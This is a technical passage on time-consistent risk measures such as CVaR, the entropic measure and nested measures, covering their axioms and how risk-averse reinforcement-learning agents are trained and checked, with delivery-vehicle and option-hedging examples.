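The two-step proof by Beiglböck and colleagues begins with a cost Y that depends only on the second step, and shows that its risk after the first step must be the same in every state. Suppose instead that this risk were at least b in some states and at most a, a smaller number, in others. Let A be an event among the higher-risk states and A′ an equally likely event among the lower-risk ones. A cost of Y − a that applies only if A happens has the same distribution as one that applies only if A′ happens, so the two have the same risk at the start. But by time consistency, the risk at the start is the risk of the later risks. For the first cost, the later risk is at least b − a on A and zero elsewhere, so the risk at the start is positive. For the second, the later risk is never above zero, so the risk at the start cannot be positive, which is a contradiction.

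The agent can therefore replace any lottery inside a larger lottery with a sure cost of equal risk, without changing the overall risk. If the first step chooses one of several lotteries and the second step runs it, the risk after the first step is the risk of the chosen lottery on its own. Time consistency then implies that the replacement leaves the overall risk unchanged. CVaR doesn't have this property. On the coin-toss trip, both routes have a CVaR of 60 and the whole trip has a CVaR of 72, so replacing each route with a sure cost of 60 would lower the trip's CVaR to 60.

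A theorem by Kolmogorov, Nagumo and de Finetti describes the rules that allow this replacement. Apart from the worst case, they all compute an average on a transformed scale, u⁻¹(E[u(X)]), for some continuous function u that always rises or always falls. The translation condition requires that adding 10 to every outcome adds 10 to the result. This holds only if u is linear, which gives the expected cost, or exponential, which gives the entropic measure.

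Kupper and Schachermayer's original proof uses a different argument, which shows why only one parameter remains. It starts with a fair bet that wins or loses a tiny amount, and adds the sure payment that brings the bet's risk to zero. By time consistency, a sequence of these compensated bets has zero risk whenever the agent stops, provided there is a fixed limit on the number of bets. With a suitable stopping rule, the sequence can approximate any bounded distribution, so the risk of one tiny bet determines the risk of every such distribution.

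They also show that without translation, but under strict monotonicity and some continuity conditions, the law-invariant, time-consistent measures are exactly those of the form u⁻¹(E[u(X)]), where u is continuous and increasing. The designer could then choose a u that rises steeply once the total cost passes 100. But the agent must know its cost so far, because a further cost of 10 matters more at 95 than at 20.

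### The entropic measure and its price

The entropic measure composes because the logarithm and the exponential cancel:

ρ_t(ρ_{t+1}(X)) = (1/γ) ln E_t[ exp( ln E_{t+1}[exp(γX)] ) ]
= (1/γ) ln E_t[ E_{t+1}[exp(γX)] ] = (1/γ) ln E_t[ exp(γX) ] = ρ_t(X).

At the icy fork, the mountain pass costs 40 with probability 0.6 and 200 with probability 0.4, and the valley road costs 120. The pass has the lower entropic risk if 0.6 e^{40γ} + 0.4 e^{200γ} < e^{120γ}, which for positive γ means γ < ln(1.5)/80 ≈ 0.0051. The vehicle applies the same test at the depot and at the fork, so re-planning at the fork does not change its route.

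The unit of γ is one divided by the unit of cost. With costs in euros and γ at 0.004, the vehicle takes the pass. If the operator switches to recording costs in cents and leaves γ unchanged, the vehicle takes the valley road. The same happens if the costs themselves double, because the limit on γ then falls to 0.0025. CVaR ranks the roads in the same order in any currency. However, the entropic risk of a sum of independent costs is exactly the sum of their entropic risks. A manager who approves the risk of each of a hundred independent vehicles has therefore also approved the fleet's total risk, which was not true of VaR.

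The measure also has no tail fraction. A designer can still derive a limit on CVaR from it. Every model q in CVaR's worst-case set multiplies probabilities by at most 1/ε, so

E_q[X] ≤ (1/γ) ln E_q[exp(γX)] ≤ (1/γ) ln( E[exp(γX)] / ε ).

CVaR at ε is therefore at most the entropic risk plus ln(1/ε)/γ. The bold policy has a CVaR of 168 at 5%, and this bound is 195 at γ = 0.04 but 332 at γ = 0.01. The designer has to choose γ with the tail in mind, and a γ that suits one policy may be poor for another.

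*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) shows that an arbitrarily small probability of a high enough cost can raise a law-invariant coherent measure by any amount, whereas VaR barely moves. The argument requires only that the risk of a mixture of two distributions is at least the weighted average of their risks, which is also true of the entropic measure with positive γ. If the bold policy has an additional 0.1% chance of a cost of 100,000, its VaR at 5% stays at 40, its CVaR rises from 168 to about 2,170, and its entropic risk at γ = 0.004 rises to about 98,300. An estimate of the entropic risk from simulated episodes would depend almost entirely on whether the simulation included that cost.

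For a pure failure indicator, the risk aversion has no effect on the agent's choices. If failure has probability p and costs 1, the entropic risk is

(1/γ) ln( 1 + p (e^γ − 1) ),

which increases with p for every γ. At γ = 5, a failure probability of 4% gives a risk of 0.386 and a bound of 5% becomes a cap of 0.425. The figures look more cautious, but the measure ranks plans exactly as failure probability does, and the cap admits the same plans.

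Of the seven kinds of trading preference that Cherrat and colleagues compare, only the mean and the entropic measure require no record of the accumulated profit, as we would expect from the theorem.

### What an auditor cannot read from a histogram

Suppose 1% of delivery trips miss their slot, at a cost of 1 each. If the cause is a single bridge that is closed 1% of the time, the nested CVaR with a tail fraction of 20% per step is 0.01/0.2 = 0.05. If the cause is two bridges that are each closed 10% of the time, and the schedule has slack for one detour, the nested CVaR is 0.25. In both cases an auditor would find about 100 missed slots in 10,000 trips, and could not tell from that count whether the operator had met a cap of 0.1 on the nested CVaR.

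To recompute the nested figure, the auditor needs to know what the vehicle had learned at each step and the probabilities of what could happen next. With two bridges, only a tenth of the trips show what happens after the vehicle finds the first bridge closed. With ten steps, most histories would never appear in the records, so the auditor would have to rely on the operator's model. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (Rojas and Lee, 2025) describes nested measures as "typically hard to interpret" and treats interpretability as the main appeal of static ones.

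Beiglböck and colleagues call a risk measure adapted-law invariant if it depends only on the distribution of the cost together with the way information about the cost arrives. With two steps, such a measure depends only on the possible conditional distributions of the cost after the first step and their probabilities. They prove that a relevant, time-consistent measure with a mild continuity property is adapted-law invariant exactly when each of its one-step measures is a law-invariant measure of the next step's risk, given what the agent knows. Nested CVaR meets this condition. A nested requirement can therefore be precise and independent of how engineers code the model, but it is a requirement on the information as well as on the costs.

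The timing of sensor information can therefore change the measured risk. On the coin-toss trip, the nested CVaR at 50% is 72 if the vehicle learns its route and the state of the track at the same moment, but 60 if it learns the route one step earlier, even though it drives the same roads and incurs the same costs in both cases. On the bridges with slack, early information instead raises the figure from 0.05 to 0.25.

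### Is the axiom worth it?

The axiomatic literature in finance treats time consistency as a property that a sound multi-period risk measure should have. Kupper and Schachermayer credit Artzner and colleagues with an explicit counterexample to CVaR's time consistency, and Riedel made consistency an axiom. In Ruszczyński's work, it also makes dynamic programming valid. The windy road shows why consistency matters in practice. If driving to the second tunnel entrance costs 1, the open road has a risk of 49 at the start against a toll of 50, so the vehicle sets out on the road. After the first gust it turns into the tunnel, whichever way the wind blew, and has paid 51 in every outcome when it could have paid 50.

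This is a strong argument against recalculating a static measure and acting on the result. It is a weaker argument for nested measures, because a vehicle that carried out its first plan would not incur 51 either.

*Time Consistency of Nonconvex Risk Measures* (Roorda and Schumacher, 2009) questions the axiom from the regulator's side. A regulator's risk figure is usually a reserve that the firm normally does not spend, rather than a price that someone will certainly pay. If next year's reserve is higher than this year's figure implied, the firm has to find capital, but it has not lost money as the vehicle has. This defence works for figures that people report and monitor, but not for an agent that chooses its actions by the figure, since every reversal then causes the agent a loss.

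Roorda and Schumacher study two notions weaker than the usual one, which they call strong consistency. Under one of these, sequential consistency, a position that is acceptable in every next state is acceptable now, and one that is unacceptable in every next state is unacceptable now. In *Membership Conditions for Consistent Families of Risk Measures* (2012), they prove that this is equivalent to requiring today's risk to lie between the lowest and highest of the later risks. The measure on the windy road breaks this rule by putting today's risk below the lowest later one, whereas recalculated CVaR can break it only by putting today's risk above the highest. Today's CVaR is never lower than the average of the later ones, because the worst share of all outcomes is at least as bad on average as an equal share made up of the worst outcomes in each state. A planner that recalculates CVaR may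 therefore refuse a plan it would accept in every next state, but it never accepts one it would refuse in all of them.

Weakening the axiom to sequential consistency admits many more measures. Kupper and Schachermayer cite a result by Weber that sequentially consistent measures that are convex and law-invariant must be shortfall risk measures. The designer chooses a loss function ℓ, and the risk is the smallest amount m for which the expected loss E[ℓ(X − m)] is at most a fixed level. These measures are sequentially consistent because if the expected loss is at most that level in every next state, its average over those states is too.

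One example is an expectile, the value m at which savings below m balance three times the costs above it. On the coin-toss trip it is 60 for the ferry, 56.25 for the track and 58.7 before the toss. Replacing the track with a sure cost of 56.25 raises the value before the toss to 59.1, so strong consistency fails and the ranking of two plans can still flip. But an auditor can estimate the expectile from a histogram, and a cap that holds in every next state also holds now. The cap property does not stop the naive planner on the ten legs, because the state in which the vehicle has crashed can never meet a 5% bound.

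The other notion, conditional consistency, is the weakest of the three under mild conditions. A position is acceptable in a later state exactly when the planner would accept, at the start, every version of it that is set to zero unless some chosen event has happened by then. Low costs on one branch therefore cannot offset high costs on another, which is also the idea of a recursive constraint. Roorda and Schumacher prove that a given starting measure has at most one later measure that satisfies this. For CVaR, that later measure is the worst outcome in any state that the agent reaches with probability P ≤ 1 − ε. A cost that counts only in such a state is zero in at least a share ε of all outcomes, so any chance of a positive cost makes the average over the worst ε positive. For more likely states, the same calculation gives the tail fractions of the tightest upper bound of Iancu and colleagues.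 Even this weak notion therefore soon leads to worst-case planning.

The entropic measure also shows the difference between these notions when its risk aversion γ changes over time. According to *Dynamic risk measures* (2010), it is fully time consistent if γ is constant. If γ falls, only the half of the condition about unacceptable positions is sure to hold, and if γ rises, only the half about acceptable ones. Suppose γ is 0.01 at the depot and 0.004 at the fork. The vehicle plans to take the valley road in icy conditions, but at the fork it takes the pass. Discounting has a similar effect even when γ is constant. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first plan counts a cost 100 steps away at 0.37 of its size, and so applies a risk aversion of 0.37γ to it. An agent that re-plans at step 100 applies the full γ and is more cautious than it planned to be.

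### Whether past risks may count

According to Roorda and Schumacher, the economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that preferences that do not follow expected utility cannot combine dynamic consistency with consequentialism, the principle that a decision depends only on what can still happen. He suggested giving up consequentialism. On this view, a risk that the agent accepted earlier may still affect its decisions after the bad outcome is no longer possible.

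An agent with a carried budget behaves this way. After surviving a fast first leg, the vehicle drives slowly because of a danger that has passed, which is reasonable if the promise was about whole trips. The rover that reads "rocky" drives into the tunnel because it would have suffered little damage if the reading had been "clear". A passenger at the icy fork cannot accept such a reason, because other people take the safe trips that offset the danger.

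Roorda and Schumacher doubt that finance and insurance can drop consequentialism, because two insurers with identical contracts and assets would then need different reserves if one had come through a riskier past. They prefer to weaken strong consistency, which suits a regulator who compares firms at one date. The choice depends on whom the risk figure has to protect. Risks already borne should count in a guarantee about whole episodes, but not in a guarantee to the people exposed from now on.

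Time consistency allows an agent to change its ranking of options after an observation. Rojas and Lee argue that it prevents adaptation in continual learning, where an agent learns for an unlimited time in a changing environment, because future observations cannot influence how risky one outcome is compared with another. But the axiom restricts today's ranking only when one option is at least as risky in every next state. With γ = 0.01, always taking the pass has an entropic risk of 32 at the depot, against 120 for always taking the valley road. If the agent then observes ice, the pass has a risk of 135 and the valley road is better, so the ranking reverses without violating the axiom. The objection is stronger if the environment changes in a way that the model excluded, because the agent then has to replace its model, and the axiom does not cover that step.

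### Choosing the measure to fit the policy

Shapiro and Li instead start with a policy and construct one-step measures under which it is time consistent, meaning that at every stage the rest of the policy is optimal. Their construction works with any law-invariant measure that satisfies monotonicity, translation and positive homogeneity, including VaR.

The construction requires that no other policy be uniformly better than the given one. In every state and for every alternative policy, there must be a set of next states that has positive probability under the alternative and in which the alternative costs at least as much in that step as the given policy. The new one-step measure subtracts the given policy's cost for the step, applies the original measure only to the outcomes in such a set, and takes the highest result over all alternatives. The given policy then has a value of exactly 0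 at every stage, and every other policy has a value of 0 or more.

Suppose the coin has assigned the rough track, and the given policy uses the carrier, which costs 65. The track costs more only in the 30% of cases where it costs 100. The new measure covers only those cases, where the track costs 35 more, so the track has a value of 35 and the carrier 0. A vehicle that re-plans will keep using the carrier. If the designer instead starts with a policy that takes the track, the relevant cases are the 70% in which the track costs nothing and the carrier costs 65 more. The carrier then has a value of 65, and the vehicle keeps to the track. The construction works for either policy, so it cannot help the designer choose between them.

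Shapiro and Li point out that the constructed measures depend on the policy and are not law invariant, so the result does not contradict the Kupper–Schachermayer theorem. An auditor also learns nothing about costs from a value of 0.

The assumption compares the costs of single steps, which makes it both too strict and too lenient. On the windy road, a policy that pays the toll of 50 at the start violates the assumption, because the open road costs nothing during the first step whatever the wind does. If the model charges all costs at the end, every policy has the same cost in the earlier steps. A policy that chooses a road that certainly costs 100 over one that certainly costs 10 then meets the assumption, and the constructed measure rates the two roads as equal. The construction can express an existing policy as the solution of a nested problem, but a designer needs another reason to believe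 that the policy is good.

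## Training and checking learned agents

For a learned agent, the evidence that it satisfies a risk constraint has to come from samples. The agent improves its policy by acting in simulated or real episodes, and the designer checks the policy the same way. A static risk measure can be estimated from complete episodes alone. A nested measure also depends on what else could have happened at each step, and an episode contains only one continuation.

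### Training for a static measure

A policy gradient method writes the policy as a formula with adjustable parameters θ and changes them step by step in the direction that lowers the objective. Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, extended such methods from a few specific measures to all coherent ones, both static and nested. Since a coherent measure is the largest expected cost over a set of models, their method finds the worst model for the current policy and differentiates the expected cost under it. For CVaR, with w as the VaR, this gives

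∇CVaR_ε(C) = (1/ε) E[ (C − w)⁺ × Σ_t ∇ ln π_θ(a_t | x_t) ],

where π_θ(a | x) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state x. The transition probabilities drop out because they do not depend on θ, so the agent can estimate the gradient without knowing them. It runs a batch of episodes, finds the cost that only the worst ε share exceeds, and makes the actions in those episodes less likely, in proportion to the excess.

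Episodes below the threshold contribute nothing to training. Cherrat and colleagues calculate that a batch of 1,000 episodes at a tail fraction of 5% is equivalent to about 50 episodes of ordinary training, and at 1% to about 10. The method also finds only a local optimum.

Other algorithms learn the whole distribution of future cost in each state. An engineer can easily turn one of them into a naive re-planner by having it choose, in each state, the action whose future cost has the lowest CVaR. Cherrat and colleagues point out that this optimises neither the static objective nor, in general, any stated one. The agent behaves like the vehicle that recalculates its CVaR in the town and always takes the back road, even though it never solves a planning problem during the trip. To avoid this, it has to use a fixed threshold and its cost so far when learning.

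### Why a nested measure needs several next states

In the town, the back road costs 60 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise, so its one-step CVaR at 40% is 30. Suppose an agent estimates this CVaR by sampling n next states from the town, computing the CVaR of the sample, and averaging the results over many episodes.

| Next states per sample | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 21.6 |
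| 5 | 28.1 |
| 10 | 29.4 |
| True value | 30 |

With only one sampled next state, the CVaR of the sample is the sampled cost itself, so the agent learns the expected cost of 12 no matter how many episodes it runs. Larger samples reduce the error but do not remove it. The estimate is too low on average because a small sample often contains no bad outcome.

For nested measures, Tamar and colleagues assume that the agent can draw independent next states for any state and action. This is possible in a simulator that can save and restore its state, but a vehicle on a real road cannot return to the same moment. In a small model, the agent visits each state often enough to collect several next states, but when positions and speeds are continuous, it may never visit the same state twice.

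Coache and Jaimungal (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures*, developed an actor-critic method for a wider class of problems. In such a method, one neural network (the critic) estimates the risk of the remaining costs in each state, and another (the actor) adjusts the policy to lower it. Their policies can change over the course of an episode, whereas those of Tamar and colleagues are stationary. They also drop positive homogeneity, so their measures have the form

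ρ(X) = max over q of { E_q[X] − penalty(q) },

which includes the entropic measure. They demonstrate the method on a trading strategy, on hedging an option and on a robot that avoids obstacles.

Zhang and Godin call this the nested approach, because it simulates further transitions inside the simulated episodes to estimate the one-step risks. This takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 episodes of 252 trading days and 100 extra next states per day, each policy evaluation requires about 25 million additional simulated transitions.

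### Learning from one next state

For CVaR, the agent can avoid the extra simulation by learning the threshold as well. Ruszczyński and Zhang describe a version in which the agent chooses a threshold η together with its action. From a single next state with value V, it then computes

η + (V − η)⁺ / ε.

At the best threshold for the back road, η = 0, each sample is 150 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, so the average is 30. Any other threshold gives a higher average, so the agent can find the best threshold by minimising the average. However, the samples are noisier than the raw costs, with a standard deviation of 60 compared with 24, so the agent needs about six times as many samples for the same precision.

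Zhang and Godin use a scoring function instead, which is a loss that is smallest on average when the estimates are correct. According to a result by Ziegel that Cherrat and colleagues cite, no scoring function exists for CVaR alone, but one exists for VaR and CVaR together. With v as the estimate of VaR, c as the estimate of CVaR and y as an observed cost, it is

S(v, c, y) = G(y) − G(c) + G′(c) [ c − v − (y − v)⁺/ε ],

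where G is any decreasing, strictly convex function. Because G′(c) is negative, minimising over v is the same as minimising v + E[(y − v)⁺]/ε, the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, and the best v is the VaR. The derivative of the average score with respect to c is G″(c) times the average of the bracket, which is zero only when c equals the CVaR.

The critic learns v and c as functions of the state, so it can train on one next state from each of many similar states instead of many next states from a single state. This works only as well as the network generalises between those states.

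In theory, every suitable G leads to the same answer, but the choice affects training because the score becomes flatter as costs grow, leaving the network little to learn from. Costs grow here because nested risk accumulates from the last day back to the first. Zhang and Godin therefore give each day its own pair of networks, train them in groups from the last day backwards, and shift each group's values by a constant to keep them small. The shift does not change the best actions, because adding a constant to the value of every next state adds the same constant to the risk. Training tended to diverge when they omitted the shift or used one network for all days.

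### How errors pass back through the stages

An error in the value of one state can change a decision made much earlier. If the agent estimates the value of the town from two next states, it gets 21.6 instead of 30. At the depot, driving then appears to have a nested risk of 40 + 21.6 = 61.6, which is less than the ferry's 65, so the vehicle drives. The correct figure for driving is 70, so the ferry was the better choice under the nested measure.

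If every next state's value is too low by the same amount, the current state's value is too low by that amount. Errors of at most e at each of T stages therefore add up to at most T × e. Errors that are small on average but large in a few states, however, can grow exponentially over the horizon. A one-step CVaR can put up to 1/ε times the normal weight on those states, so the average error can grow by up to that factor at each stage.

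This growth appears in the guarantee that Ruszczyński and Zhang prove for their learning method. They first change the risk measure so that small samples no longer give biased estimates. Their mini-batch measure is the expected result of drawing N next states and applying an ordinary risk measure to that sample. If N is 2 and the ordinary measure is the worst case, the risk is the expected cost of the worse of two next states. Under this new measure, the correct value for the back road is 21.6, and each sampled pair of next states gives an unbiased estimate of it.

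Under this measure, a fast leg with a 4% chance of a crash counts as 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%. A designer can convert a bound δ on the probability of failure over the whole episode into a cap of 1 − (1 − δ)^N on the nested risk, which is 9.75% for δ = 5% and N = 2. The formula is the same as for a nested CVaR, with N replacing 1/ε. The proof uses a similar backward induction and relies on the fact that the lowest of N survival probabilities, raised to the power N, never exceeds their product.

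To learn in large problems, the method describes each state-action pair by d features, non-negative numbers that add up to one. It assumes that the one-step risk of any pair is the average of d unknown risk measures, weighted by these features. The value of an action is then linear in the features, so the agent can estimate it by regression on all past episodes. At each step the agent observes N next states and continues from one of them, chosen at random. It also lowers its cost estimates where it has little data, to encourage exploration.

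The guarantee limits the regret, the total amount by which the nested risk of the policies used in K episodes exceeds that of the best policy. With high probability, and apart from logarithmic factors, the regret grows as

d^{3/2} × H × (1 + N + N² + … + N^{H−1}) × √K,

where H is the number of stages. For eight stages the sum in brackets is 8 for N = 1, which is ordinary risk-neutral learning, and 255 for N = 2. The guarantee therefore requires about 1,000 times as many episodes to promise the same average regret. Mixing the measure equally with the expected cost replaces N in the sum by 1.5, which reduces it to 49. Ruszczyński and Zhang note that exponential growth with the horizon is unavoidable in general, since earlier work proved a lower bound of this kind for the entropic measure.

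Their experiments needed far fewer episodes than this bound suggests. In one of them, eight jobs of random value arrive one at a time, and the agent has to assign each to a remaining worker before it knows the value of later jobs. Theory shows that the best risk-averse policy for fixed rewards is the risk-neutral policy for a more pessimistic distribution of job values. With the weights they used, the agent plans as if a job had a 62.5% chance of being worth less than half the maximum, when the true chance is 50%. After training, the risk-averse policy's reward had a 3.8% lower standard deviation and a 0.7% lower average than the risk-neutral policy's.

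In another experiment, the agent divided three units of capital at each stage among five options with unknown returns. Over eight stages, the risk-averse policy reduced the standard deviation by 2.8% and the average reward by 0.4%. Over four stages, it sometimes also had the higher average reward. Ruszczyński and Zhang think this is because the linear model was crude and caution made the policy less sensitive to the model's errors. Most of these experiments used a faster version of the algorithm that re-optimises only 1% of the stored data in each pass. On the assignment problem, this version cut the training time for N = 2 from 1,907 to 835 seconds without reducing the average reward, but the guarantee does not cover it.

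### Static against nested training

Ruszczyński and Zhang compare risk-averse with risk-neutral learning in experiments outside finance. Zhang and Godin directly compare nested with static training. Their agent has sold a one-year option on a basket of four American bank shares and trades the shares every day to offset the payoff, at a cost of 0.1% per trade. The basket starts at about 100 dollars and the option is worth about 12. One kind of policy minimises a nested CVaR with the same tail fraction every day, and the other minimises the static CVaR of the final loss. They trained both kinds at four tail fractions and tested them on 10,000 simulated years.

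The table gives the static CVaR of the final loss, in dollars, at the tail fraction used in training. The logarithmic and rational scores are two of the six choices of G tested.

| Tail fraction | Static training | Nested, logarithmic score | Nested, rational score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 3.76 | 4.57 | 4.31 |
| 5% | 4.16 | 4.89 | 5.32 |
| 2.5% | 4.81 | 6.59 | 6.75 |
| 1% | 9.42 | 10.97 | 8.81 |

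Static training gives the lower tail loss in the first three rows, as expected, because it minimises that loss. At 5%, the nested policy with the logarithmic score also lost 1.11 dollars on average, while the static policy gained 0.22, a difference of about 11% of the option's price. The nested policy's results varied less, with a standard deviation of 1.71 against 2.64.

The last row reflects failed training more than a property of the risk measures. The static policy trained at 5% loses an average of only 5.26 in the worst 1% of years, so it does much better on the 1% criterion than the policy trained for that criterion. Zhang and Godin suspect that the training batches contained too few extreme losses. A designer can detect such a failure with little extra computation by evaluating every trained policy under every tail fraction.

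The policies also differ during the year. On a volatile path that Zhang and Godin examine, the static policy generally holds more shares. They explain that the average return on these shares serves as a buffer against a loss at the end, but holding them makes the policy's wealth fluctuate more along the way. The nested policy avoids this because it accounts for each day's risk separately.

The static policy's risk grows as the time to maturity shortens, and Zhang and Godin measured this increase in tests on shorter options. The figures are again static CVaRs at 5% for policies trained at 5%, and the nested policy uses the logarithmic score.

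| Months to maturity | Static training | Nested training |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.16 | 4.89 |
| 10 | 4.16 | 4.34 |
| 8 | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| 6 | 4.35 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 4.60 | 3.58 |
| 2 | 4.63 | 3.58 |

When eight months or less remain, the nested policy has the lower risk even by the static measure. A static agent that re-planned at that point would therefore have reason to drop its old plan. The experiment does not show how much it would gain, because neither agent re-planned and the comparison includes no static policy newly trained for the shorter period.

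The comparison may also be unfair to static training. The agents' state leaves out the cash account, on the grounds that adding a constant to the loss does not change the best action. This is true for the nested measure, but under a static CVaR objective the best action depends on the accumulated profit. A static policy with that information might have an even lower tail loss. Zhang and Godin also used one fixed random seed, so the results do not show how much the figures vary between training runs.

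Their estimates of the nested risk differ much more than the tail losses do. At a tail fraction of 5%, the critic with the logarithmic score estimates the nested risk of its policy at 137 dollars, about eight times the static figure and eleven times the price of the option. The critic with the rational score estimates only 108 dollars for its own policy, which makes that policy look safer. Zhang and Godin then used the nested approach to train a separate critic on each finished policy. These critics estimated the risks at 150 and 154 dollars respectively, so the policy that looked safer was slightly worse, and its original critic had understated the risk by 30%.

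### Tasks without episodes

A warehouse robot or power grid controller may run for years without a natural end, so a bound on the failure probability of the whole episode becomes meaningless. With a failure risk of 0.01% per step, the probability of at least one failure is 63% after 10,000 steps and approaches 100% over time.

Rojas and Lee propose two requirements for a risk measure in such a task. The agent must be able to compute it from observations over a finite period, and new observations must keep affecting the agent's risk assessments and behaviour forever. They argue that static measures fail because a measure over an unlimited future needs unlimited memory, while one that ends at a fixed time leaves out everything afterwards. They object to nested measures because, as described in the previous section, they think time consistency prevents adaptation.

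The agent needs to remember only its running cost and a threshold, so the memory argument is too strong. Discounting causes a more practical problem. With a discount factor of 0.99, costs after 500 steps count for less than 1% of their size. If the running cost is already above the threshold, the agent minimises expected cost from then on. If it is far below, later costs normally can't bring the total up to the threshold, so the agent becomes indifferent to them. In both cases, the measure no longer makes the agent cautious about rare, large losses.

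Rojas and Lee introduce ergodic risk measures for continuing tasks and illustrate them with an agent that optimises its long-run average reward per step. An engineer can also specify the CVaR of the cost per step over a long period and estimate it from a single long log. This requires the agent to keep returning to the same states, a condition that also rules out the kind of inconsistency in Haviv's example.

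An agent that re-plans can still violate a limit on a long-run average, even if each of its plans meets the limit. Suppose a delivery vehicle may drive fast on at most one leg in five in the long run, and it values early rewards more than late ones. A finite period of fast driving does not change the long-run average, so the vehicle can always improve its plan by driving fast now and slowly later. If it re-plans after every leg, it drives fast forever. A limit on fast driving over the last 100 legs prevents this, provided that the vehicle counts the legs it has already driven.

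### Checking an agent that re-plans

Testing a risk constraint on paper requires a model that the designer can solve. For a trained agent, the designer can run a similar test on samples.

1. Test the complete system that will operate, including the policy, the rule for re-planning, the stored budget, the fallback and any software that can restart it. If the agent continues to learn after deployment, treat every update as a re-plan.
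2. Run complete episodes with re-planning switched on. Repeat them with the same random events and re-planning switched off.
3. At every re-plan, log the state, the cost so far, the threshold in force, the risk of the rest of the old plan and the risk of the new plan.
4. Estimate the whole-episode risk from the complete runs and compare it with the bound and with the first plan.
5. Search the logs for thresholds that restart, and compare the predicted risks with what happened.
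6. Restart the simulator from logged states to examine unlikely branches.

On the ten-leg trip with a 5% bound, the naive planner crashes in about 4% of runs without re-planning and 33.5% with it.

| Before leg | Threshold in force | Risk of the rest of the old plan | Risk of the new plan | Threshold with a carried budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | – | 4% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 0% | 4% | 1.04% |
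| 3 | 5% | 0% | 4% | below 0 |

The threshold can rise during a single run even when the agent carries its budget correctly. On the mountain pass, it rises from 5% to 40% or more when the fork turns out to be icy. A test for faults should therefore average the threshold over all runs, counting runs that have already failed as 100%. If the agent carries its budget correctly, this average never rises, because the budgets for the next states average to no more than the current one. On the ten legs, a carried budget gives an average of 0.96 × 1.04% + 4% = 5% after the first leg. The naive planner's average is 0.96 × 5% + 4% = 8.8% after the first leg and 36.8% after the tenth.

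The designer should also calculate this average separately for runs that re-plan in the same state, because unused budget on common branches can hide a restart on a rare one. With a nested measure, the one-step risk measure replaces the average. With the recursive constraint of Ho and colleagues, every run has to pass.

The same logs can show that the agent's model is wrong. Before every step, the agent records its estimate of the probability that the step will cause a crash. If these estimates are right, their sum over all runs differs from the number of crashes only by chance. Suppose the vehicle assumes a 4% risk on each fast leg, but the true risk is 6%. In 1,000 runs by the naive planner, the logged risks add up to about 308, but about 461 runs end in a crash.

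### How many runs, and what they can support

If an agent completes 59 runs without a failure, the designer can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below 5%. However, an agent with a true failure probability of 4% has only a 9% chance of passing this test. To give that agent a 90% chance of passing a test at the same confidence, the designer needs about 3,700 runs. An agent whose true risk is well below 5% needs far fewer.

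A CVaR requirement needs extra care because the CVaR of a sample is on average too low, as it was on the back road. The designer can avoid this by choosing a threshold w from one set of runs and then averaging w + (C − w)⁺/ε over a new set. By the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, the expected value of this average is at least the true CVaR for any w. But no formula can account for outcomes that never occur in the runs. An outcome with a probability of 0.1% is missing from 37% of samples of 1,000 runs.

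| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| At most 5% of episodes end in failure | Complete runs with re-planning on |
| The worst 5% of episodes cost at most 100 on average | Complete runs with re-planning on |
| The failure probability is at most 5% from every state the agent reaches | Many continuations from each such state |
| The nested CVaR is at most r | Many next states from each state, at every stage |

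Complete runs are enough to check any claim about a law-invariant risk measure, even if nobody knows the model, so they can also come from a physical vehicle. They are enough to check a claim about a particular state only if enough of them pass through that state. Of 10,000 trips over the mountain pass, about 1,000 reach the icy fork, which is enough to find the 40% crash risk there. Checking a state that the agent reaches once in 10,000 trips requires restarting the simulator repeatedly from the logged state. Each restart has to restore the agent's budget and cost so far along with its position, or the agent will get a fresh budget.

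Checking a claim about nested risk by simulating every alternative at every step soon becomes impossible, because 100 next states at each of ten steps give 10^20 paths. In a model with 1,000 states, the designer can instead work backwards from the last step and reuse the value of each state, which takes about a million simulated transitions for a fixed policy. Each sample's CVaR is again slightly too low, so the samples have to be large.

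When there are too many states to compute values exactly, the designer has to rely on a learned critic and check it locally. The designer picks logged states at random, restarts the simulator many times from each, and applies the one-step risk measure to the next cost plus the critic's value of the next state. The result should match the critic's value of the starting state. Even very small differences matter because they can add up over the episode. In the study by Zhang and Godin, the logarithmic critic's estimate was $12.73 below the separate critic's, an average of only five cents for each of the 252 trading days.
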